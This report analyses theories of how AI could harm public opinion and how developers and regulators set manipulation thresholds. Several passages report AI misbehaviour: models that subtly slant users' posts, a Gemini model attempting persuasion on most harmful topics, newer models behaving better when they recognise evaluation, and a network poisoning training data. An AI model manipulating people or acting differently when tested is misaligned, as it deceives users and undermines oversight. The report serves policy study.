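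Bot networks have already used language models to talk with real people. In 2023, researchers found fox8, a network of more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams. The bots talked with one another and with real users, which tricked X's software into recommending their posts, according to Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), by one of the researchers. They found the network because its operators had forgotten to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. In 2024, a Clemson University team found at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real people about the American election, according to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024). Elise Thomas, who uncovered another pro-Trump network that year, saw little sign that it was influencing anyone.

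USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes research in which agents coordinated without human direction. The research shows that the technology works, but not that anyone has used it on a real audience.

Reports from 2026 disagree about how far real operations have gone. American officials say Iran, China and private Israeli companies have begun to run fully autonomous campaigns, according to Ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, which relays a New York Times investigation. One of the companies, IntelEye, acknowledged buying about 10,000 social media accounts and having AI agents run about 1,000 of them. It said the model chose the topics and wrote the posts, but that the project was defensive research, not an influence campaign. Meta said the activity appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create fake accounts,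 and that its automated systems had removed most of them.

In the October 2026 paper on Africa, however, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. They distinguish four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of AI personas that push the same line.
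3. Agents adapt their messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

There is good evidence for the first two levels. IntelEye's accounts had more autonomy than the second level requires, but some supported Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, so they were not faking agreement. Nobody has publicly shown that a swarm changed a community's opinion.

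Coordination may never have been the difficult part. A swarm still needs accounts that survive moderation and posts that people see, and Cyabra's figures suggest that most fake accounts lack an audience. Schroeder and colleagues themselves expect operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones, because people can supply trusted accounts and local knowledge.

Researchers could test the fake-consensus theory by asking people how many of their neighbours hold a certain view. If a large, undetected swarm reached a community and people's estimates there did not change, the theory would be wrong, even if the posts had persuaded a few people directly.

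### Small nudges from everyday assistants

If a popular assistant leans slightly in one direction, it could shift many people a little, and each of them may then influence others. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a shortage of time for personal conversation limits persuasion today, and that AI assistants and companions could remove that limit. The harm would depend more on how many people use a model than on how clever it is.

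*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, examined one way this might happen. Some platforms offer to improve users' posts before publication. In the study, nine models were asked to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism, while preserving the author's meaning. Software then scored the opinion in each original and each rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

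The difference between the two scores is the measured bias. In the main analysis, the researchers used similar numbers of posts from each side and dropped rewrites that had switched sides, since the post's author would probably reject those. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". Models from other companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text. Such shared biases would not cancel out across a population, as opposing biases partly would.

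A model's stated opinions did not reliably predict how it edited users' posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable views but made users' posts less favourable. A developer who only asked a model for its opinions could therefore miss bias in its edits.

The study measured changes in text, not in people. No participants decided whether to accept the edits, and nobody tested whether the edited posts persuaded readers. To estimate wider effects, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which each person repeatedly updates their opinion:

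*new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion that their contacts express*

Here *s* is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The AI edits what the contacts express, pulling it towards a fixed point, and *m* is the share of the author's own opinion that survives the edit. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and gives and receives the same total influence, then:

*long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − s) ÷ [s + (1 − s) × (1 − m)]*

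Suppose that *m* is 0.9 and the AI's edits initially shift the average expressed opinion by 2 points out of 100. The eventual shift in what people believe depends heavily on how stubborn they are:

| Stubbornness | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.5 points |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 points |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 points |

The same bias can grow almost fivefold or nearly disappear. The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, to whom they assigned synthetic opinions. When 60% of the simulated users passed every post through Gemma, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure is the largest result across a range of assumptions, not an estimate for any real platform.

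The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) puts the measured bias and its possible accumulation across networks in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think the researchers had observed the spread, which they only simulated. LinkedIn has also withdrawn one of the best-known products of this kind, a feature that offered to improve users' posts, after more than two years.

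Bias can also come from a company's instructions to its model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the author's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed that instruction, they could no longer detect the imbalance. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the result may not hold for the feature as a whole.

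Outsiders can try to influence assistants too. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models. This gets around the attention bottleneck, because people would encounter the propaganda later in a chatbot's answers, without having to visit the websites.

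Kalla's eight-week experiment is the best evidence against the theory, since a covertly slanted assistant barely changed its users' views. But he randomly assigned individuals, so any influence they had on their friends would not show up in the comparison. A stronger test would assign whole communities to a slanted or an unslanted assistant for a year or more. If opinions in the two groups did not diverge, it would be hard to argue that small nudges accumulate.

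### Rivalry and control

Most campaigns have opponents who can also use AI. If one party's chatbot moves voters 10 points towards it and the other party's moves the same voters 10 points back, the net effect is zero. It would still be zero if better models raised both figures to 15. Jones and Bergen thought this kind of cancellation was possible.

The two sides' effects cancel only if both sides reach the same people with equally good tools. If only one side's model improved, the net effect would be 15 − 10 = 5 points, so the danger would depend on the gap between the models, not on how persuasive either one was. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways power could become concentrated. Rich companies, campaigns and governments may get better access to the best systems. Even if everyone has equal access, the companies that build the models may gain power because they can decide which positions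 a model will argue for.

The evidence on unequal access is fairly reassuring, because small models have been roughly as persuasive as much larger ones in short messages and, with extra training, in conversation. A poorly funded campaign may therefore lose little by using a cheap model, though it would still have less to spend on reaching people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could even help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

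Control by suppliers is harder to dismiss. A single line in X's instructions tilted Grok's explanations, and users of the feature would have had no easy way to notice. A model may also help one campaign more than another. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for the more liberal position and by 11.8 when it argued for the more conservative one. The other three models showed the same imbalance. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a side, so conservatives may have been easier to persuade on those two issues.

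Honest groups may also be unable to offset the influence of dishonest ones. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms used with good intentions would be at a disadvantage, because platforms reward outrage and fear, and because honest groups can't ethically deceive or impersonate people. Even if two misleading campaigns cancelled out each other's effects on votes, they could leave voters worse informed.

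Researchers could test whether opposing chatbots cancel each other out by having each participant talk to chatbots from both sides, in random order. If equally good models still left people far from their original views, for instance because the last one to speak had the advantage, rivalry would protect people less than the theory implies. The concentration theory would be weaker if cheap models kept matching the best ones and people could easily switch away from a supplier that biased its answers.

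### Loss of trust

A fake can do harm even if nobody believes it. As people learn that AI can imitate any voice or face, they may start to doubt genuine recordings too. Politicians caught on tape can then claim that the tape is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Schroeder and colleagues add that some propagandists may want people to discover their bots, since the discovery itself spreads confusion. People may also accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. According to SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming* (2026), co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less, which could benefit celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to get noticed.

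General suspicion does the most harm when fakes are rare, but it can reduce errors when they are common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 videos are fake. Someone who believes all of them makes 10 errors. Someone who rejects half of each kind at random makes 50, because they accept 5 fakes and reject 45 genuine videos. If 60 of the 100 were fake, the believer would make 60 errors and the sceptic would still make 50. While fakes are rare, warnings about them may also make people more suspicious than the facts justify.

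The deepfake study by Clark and Lewandowsky offers some experimental support for this. A general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less convinced by a genuine video. If such warnings reduce trust, it could fall even where few fakes circulate, and improvements in AI could do damage through news coverage alone.

However, trust in the media, science and government was falling before generative AI, and politicians denied true stories long before they could claim the evidence was AI-generated. The marginal effect of AI is what that claim adds to an ordinary denial. Researchers could measure it by showing people a genuine scandal followed by either "that is a lie" or "that is AI", and comparing how many people believe the politician. If the two denials worked equally well, AI would have added nothing to the liar's dividend in that case.

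People may also adapt sensibly. Schroeder and colleagues think some will return to professional journalism and other verified sources, and that private groups may have better conversations than open platforms. The theory would be wrong if growing awareness of fakes made people better at telling true from false without lowering their trust in true information.

### Telling the theories apart

Because the theories locate the harm in different places, researchers can compare them by looking at what changes and what stays the same.

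| Theory | What should change as AI improves or spreads | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper content | Genuine views of false posts rise | How convincing each post is |
| Gradually stronger persuasion | The effect of each conversation rises a little with each generation | The number of false posts |
| A persuasion threshold | Many people suddenly trust one AI above all other sources | The results of earlier, weaker models |
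| Fake consensus | People overestimate how many others hold a view | How convincing each post is |
| Everyday assistants | Communities drift towards the lean of the assistant they use | The number of influence operations |
| Cancellation | Each side's effect grows when it campaigns alone | The result when both sides campaign |
| Concentrated power | Results increasingly favour whoever has or controls the best model | The average persuasiveness of models |
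| Loss of trust | People reject more genuine information | How many people believe fakes |

Most of these theories can be true at the same time. Cheap content makes it easier to run a swarm with many voices, and the attention bottleneck limits the effect of both. The gradual-growth and threshold theories differ only in what they predict for the future, so the small gains that researchers have measured so far fit either one. Cancellation and concentrated power can't both describe the same contest, but they could describe different ones. For example, the effects of AI use by two national parties might cancel out, while a local candidate without AI loses to an opponent who has it.

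Loss of trust would make fake consensus less persuasive, because people who assume strangers online are bots will ignore their opinions. It could also make everyday assistants more influential. Someone who no longer believes what they read on social media may ask a chatbot instead, which would make them less vulnerable to bot swarms but more exposed to the chatbot's slant.

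## How developers and regulators set thresholds

Nobody yet knows which of these theories is right, but AI developers still have to decide whether to release their models. Many developers rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the companies disagree about whether to include manipulation.

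### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a critical capability level, in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

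The threshold applies only when people interact with the model, so it doesn't cover propaganda articles or posts from fake accounts, whose readers never talk to the model. The harm also has to be severe. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such threshold for manipulation.

A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. Because this baseline stays fixed as new models are released, small gains from one Gemini model to the next would still add up.

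The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, to warn that a model might cross that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. The response is usually to add safeguards, but the company can instead adjust the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Before general release, a model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

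Google DeepMind describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory and has not published a number for either level, so outsiders can't check how close a model came to either one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Changes in method can also change whether a model reaches a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind then revised its assessments to focus more on real-world harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro came out below the threshold. The revision may well have improved the assessments, but it makes earlier and later results hard to compare.

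### The results for Gemini

None of the Gemini results in the table reached the alert threshold for manipulation.

| Model | Date | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | More effective than information cards on most measures, with no significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Largest odds ratio of 3.6 against a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro |
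| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Some influence on beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Judged from the 3.7 Flash results, because its relevant capabilities had not materially improved |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants in the UK. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, and the other 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers found no sign that it was more successful. They based their decision mainly on how well the manipulation worked, because the threshold concerns misuse. Someone who wants to manipulate people can tell the model to do it, so the model's own tendency to manipulate matters less.

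The test was too small to detect modest differences between models. If the 421 people had been split equally between two models, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. A new model could be several points more effective than the last one without the test finding a significant difference.

The odds ratio of 3.6 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) is also hard to translate into harm, because the number of extra people who change their minds depends on how many would do so after reading the cards. If 20% would change their minds after reading the cards, a ratio of 3.6 means 47% would after talking to the chatbot, or 27 more people in a hundred. If only 2% would after reading the cards, the same ratio means about 7% would after talking to the chatbot, or five more people in a hundred.

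The odds ratio also depends on the topic. In the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 49% of people who discussed finance with the manipulative version of Gemini 3 Pro strengthened their view, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. That is an odds ratio of about 4.7, well above 3.6, for the same model. A company that sets its threshold as an odds ratio therefore has to specify the topic and the cards it will use.

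Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) acknowledges that tests may not bring out everything a model can do, and that attackers could operate on a larger scale. Newer models may also recognise tests, and might then manipulate people less than they would elsewhere. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, notes that the model is much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors. The review also accuses Google of switching between two older models for comparison so that Argon always looks better. A fixed baseline prevents this only if the company uses it for every result it publishes.

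### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, and rated GPT-4o medium risk in that category. It dropped the category in April 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that OpenAI stopped assessing this risk before release and chose to monitor for manipulation afterwards. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

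The 2025 framework limits tracking to risks that meet five criteria. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Net new means that people could not have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. This last criterion tests for marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline, much like Google DeepMind's test.

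Persuasion fits these criteria badly. Propaganda existed long before 2021, its effects usually build up gradually, and nobody can measure its total harm. But the criteria favour risks that are easy to observe. A slow loss of trust could do great damage without being instantaneous, and researchers might not be able to measure it until late. Critics such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called OpenAI's decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

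Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to handle harms that a company can stop in time. OpenAI can close an account running a network of fake news sites, but it can't undo a deception that spread the day before an election or monitor how people use the open-weight models it has released.

Anthropic also left persuasion out of its thresholds. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, said that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but that the capability was not well enough understood to include. The company instead treats influence operations as a breach of its usage rules. Its system cards for new models report tests of whether Claude refuses harmful requests, including for help with influence operations, and whether it wrongly refuses legitimate ones. These tests measure propensity and don't show how persuasive Claude's output would be if a propagandist got past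 the refusals, although Anthropic's threat reports give some evidence about the cases it catches.

Other companies have moved towards Google DeepMind's approach. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as a dual-use capability, one with both beneficial and harmful uses.

### The EU's Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires developers to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Both companies have therefore promised to assess manipulation in Europe, even if their own thresholds leave out persuasion.

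The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It puts particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. Unlike Google DeepMind's definition, the Code's doesn't require the audience to talk to the model, so a swarm of fake accounts could qualify.

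Developers have to estimate the risk and compare it with limits they set in advance. They define these limits as measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may also include its propensities or an estimate of the harm. The Code doesn't supply the numbers. One company could use an odds ratio and another the share of harmful requests a model accepts, and regulators would struggle to tell which was stricter. METR (2025) has published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the Code, but warns that the template may not be fully compliant and may not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

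Article 5 of the AI Act separately prohibits certain manipulative practices, such as subliminal techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Testers can't ethically cause such harm, so they have to judge whether a model would do serious harm outside the test from milder effects, such as a change in how people divide an imaginary investment. The researchers add that slight harm to each individual could amount to great harm across a society, which a test for significant harm to one person would miss.

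### California's emphasis on marginal risk

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which an expert group wrote for the state's governor in 2025, advised lawmakers to centre policy on marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, had helped develop the six-step method for assessing misuse of open-weight models.

California's SB 53, passed later that year, partly reflects this advice. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, but does not count risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and its list of the kinds of conduct that count does not include manipulation.

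Focusing on marginal risk is a problem for regulating persuasion if lawmakers wait for direct evidence before acting. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point in an election could matter and still be undetectable, so finding no measurable difference would be weak evidence about whether a rule was needed. Lawmakers could use the marginal-risk question to decide what companies must measure, such as a chatbot's effect compared with a human canvasser's, without first requiring proof that elections had changed.

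### Thresholds for open-weight models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a November 2026 proposal from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, recommends stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed models of equal capability, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. It includes large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the risks that could stop a release.

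Under one proposal, developers would test both the model they plan to publish and what attackers could make of it by retraining it. They would then rate the model green, yellow or red. A green model could be released in full, a yellow one would need restrictions, such as access only for approved users, and a red one would stay unreleased until a new assessment. The rating would also depend on a society's defences, so the same model could be acceptable where people are good at spotting misinformation and unacceptable elsewhere. Accounting for these differences is sensible in principle but difficult in practice, since anyone in the world can download openly released weights.

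How much scrutiny a model gets depends on how it compares with the best closed models. One that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little to what people can already do.

This is less convincing for persuasion than for most other risks, because a model can be far behind the frontier in general ability but close to it in persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they retrained a small Llama model. The comparison should therefore use persuasiveness, measured after retraining. The proposal does at least address gradual increases in risk. It calls for developers to review periodically whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

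### When a rival has already released a similar model

Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider competitors' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also considers other factors, including how well the safeguards work and how often people have misused such models. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The same argument can justify weaker security for a model's weights. The framework doesn't commit the company to announce when it relies on this argument.

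The clause adds a second baseline to the decision, one that moves as rivals release new models. In the earlier invented example, a campaign changed 250 minds with human writers, 290 with a rival's model and 300 with the new chatbot. Google DeepMind would compare the new chatbot with the human writers, since its threshold assumes a world without generative AI. Even after correctly finding that the chatbot crossed the threshold, the company could release it with lighter safeguards because it changed only ten more minds than the rival's model.

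OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. If a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards in such a case, but would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Neither company had a threshold for persuasion, so these clauses did not directly apply to it.

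The EU Code also lets developers compare models, but on different terms. A developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that has been fully assessed and found to have acceptable risks. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to judge this. It therefore can't use a rival's careless release to justify lowering its own standards.

A developer would struggle to show that a rival's model was equally manipulative. Google DeepMind reports odds ratios relative to information cards, while Hackenburg and colleagues report points on an agreement scale relative to a neutral chat. Converting one measure into the other requires the original data. Outside tests such as InfoOps Bench show which models readily write propaganda, but that is not evidence that those models are persuasive. Before using such a clause, a developer could run both models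 in the same experiment and publish the result.

### Efficacy, propensity and observed misuse

These policies use three kinds of evidence, and a threshold could be based on any of them. A developer could act when a model changes enough minds in an experiment (efficacy), when it tries to manipulate people or helps others do so too often (propensity), or when investigators find enough real harm (observed misuse). The same model can be below one threshold and above another. Gemini 3 Pro was below Google DeepMind's alert threshold for efficacy, but it would have exceeded a strict propensity threshold, because Kowal and colleagues found that on its low reasoning setting it tried to persuade people on about 90% of the most harmful topics.

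The table shows how each threshold would probably handle five situations.

| Situation | Efficacy | Propensity | Observed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot persuades people with accurate, balanced arguments | Caught, though it may be harmless | Not caught | Not caught |
| A model writes ordinary propaganda cheaply in 20 languages | Missed if each text is no better than a human's | Caught if the test includes such requests | Caught if the developer can see the operation |
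| Someone retrains an open-weight model to deceive people | Caught only if testers retrain it first | Caught only if testers retrain it first | Often missed, because it runs on private machines |
| A model behaves better when it recognises a test | May be missed | May be missed | Could be caught after release |
| A popular assistant leans slightly to one side | Probably too small to detect | Missed if the lean is only in what it emphasises | Missed, because nobody is misusing it |

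An efficacy threshold comes closest to measuring outcome harm, but it leaves out reach. Suppose one model talks to 10,000 people and changes the minds of 10% of them, while another talks to a million and changes the minds of 2%. The first changes 1,000 minds and the second 20,000, but a 5% threshold would flag only the first. Developers could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for products with large audiences.

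Propensity tests are cheap enough to repeat for every version of a model. But a model's use of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict whether it will persuade people, so a low score is weak evidence that it can't. A developer can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in other situations.

A threshold based on observed misuse gives warning only after some harm has happened. The amount of misuse a company observes also depends on how hard it looks. A company that closed its investigations team would find fewer influence operations and might seem to have a safer model. Any such threshold would need a minimum standard for the company's investigations, and preferably outside investigators as well.

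None of the three would reliably catch the slightly biased assistant. A developer could look for it by asking each new version the same political questions, having people from different parties rate the answers, and comparing the average lean with that of a fixed earlier version. The developer could then set a limit on the lean and tighten it as the number of users grew.
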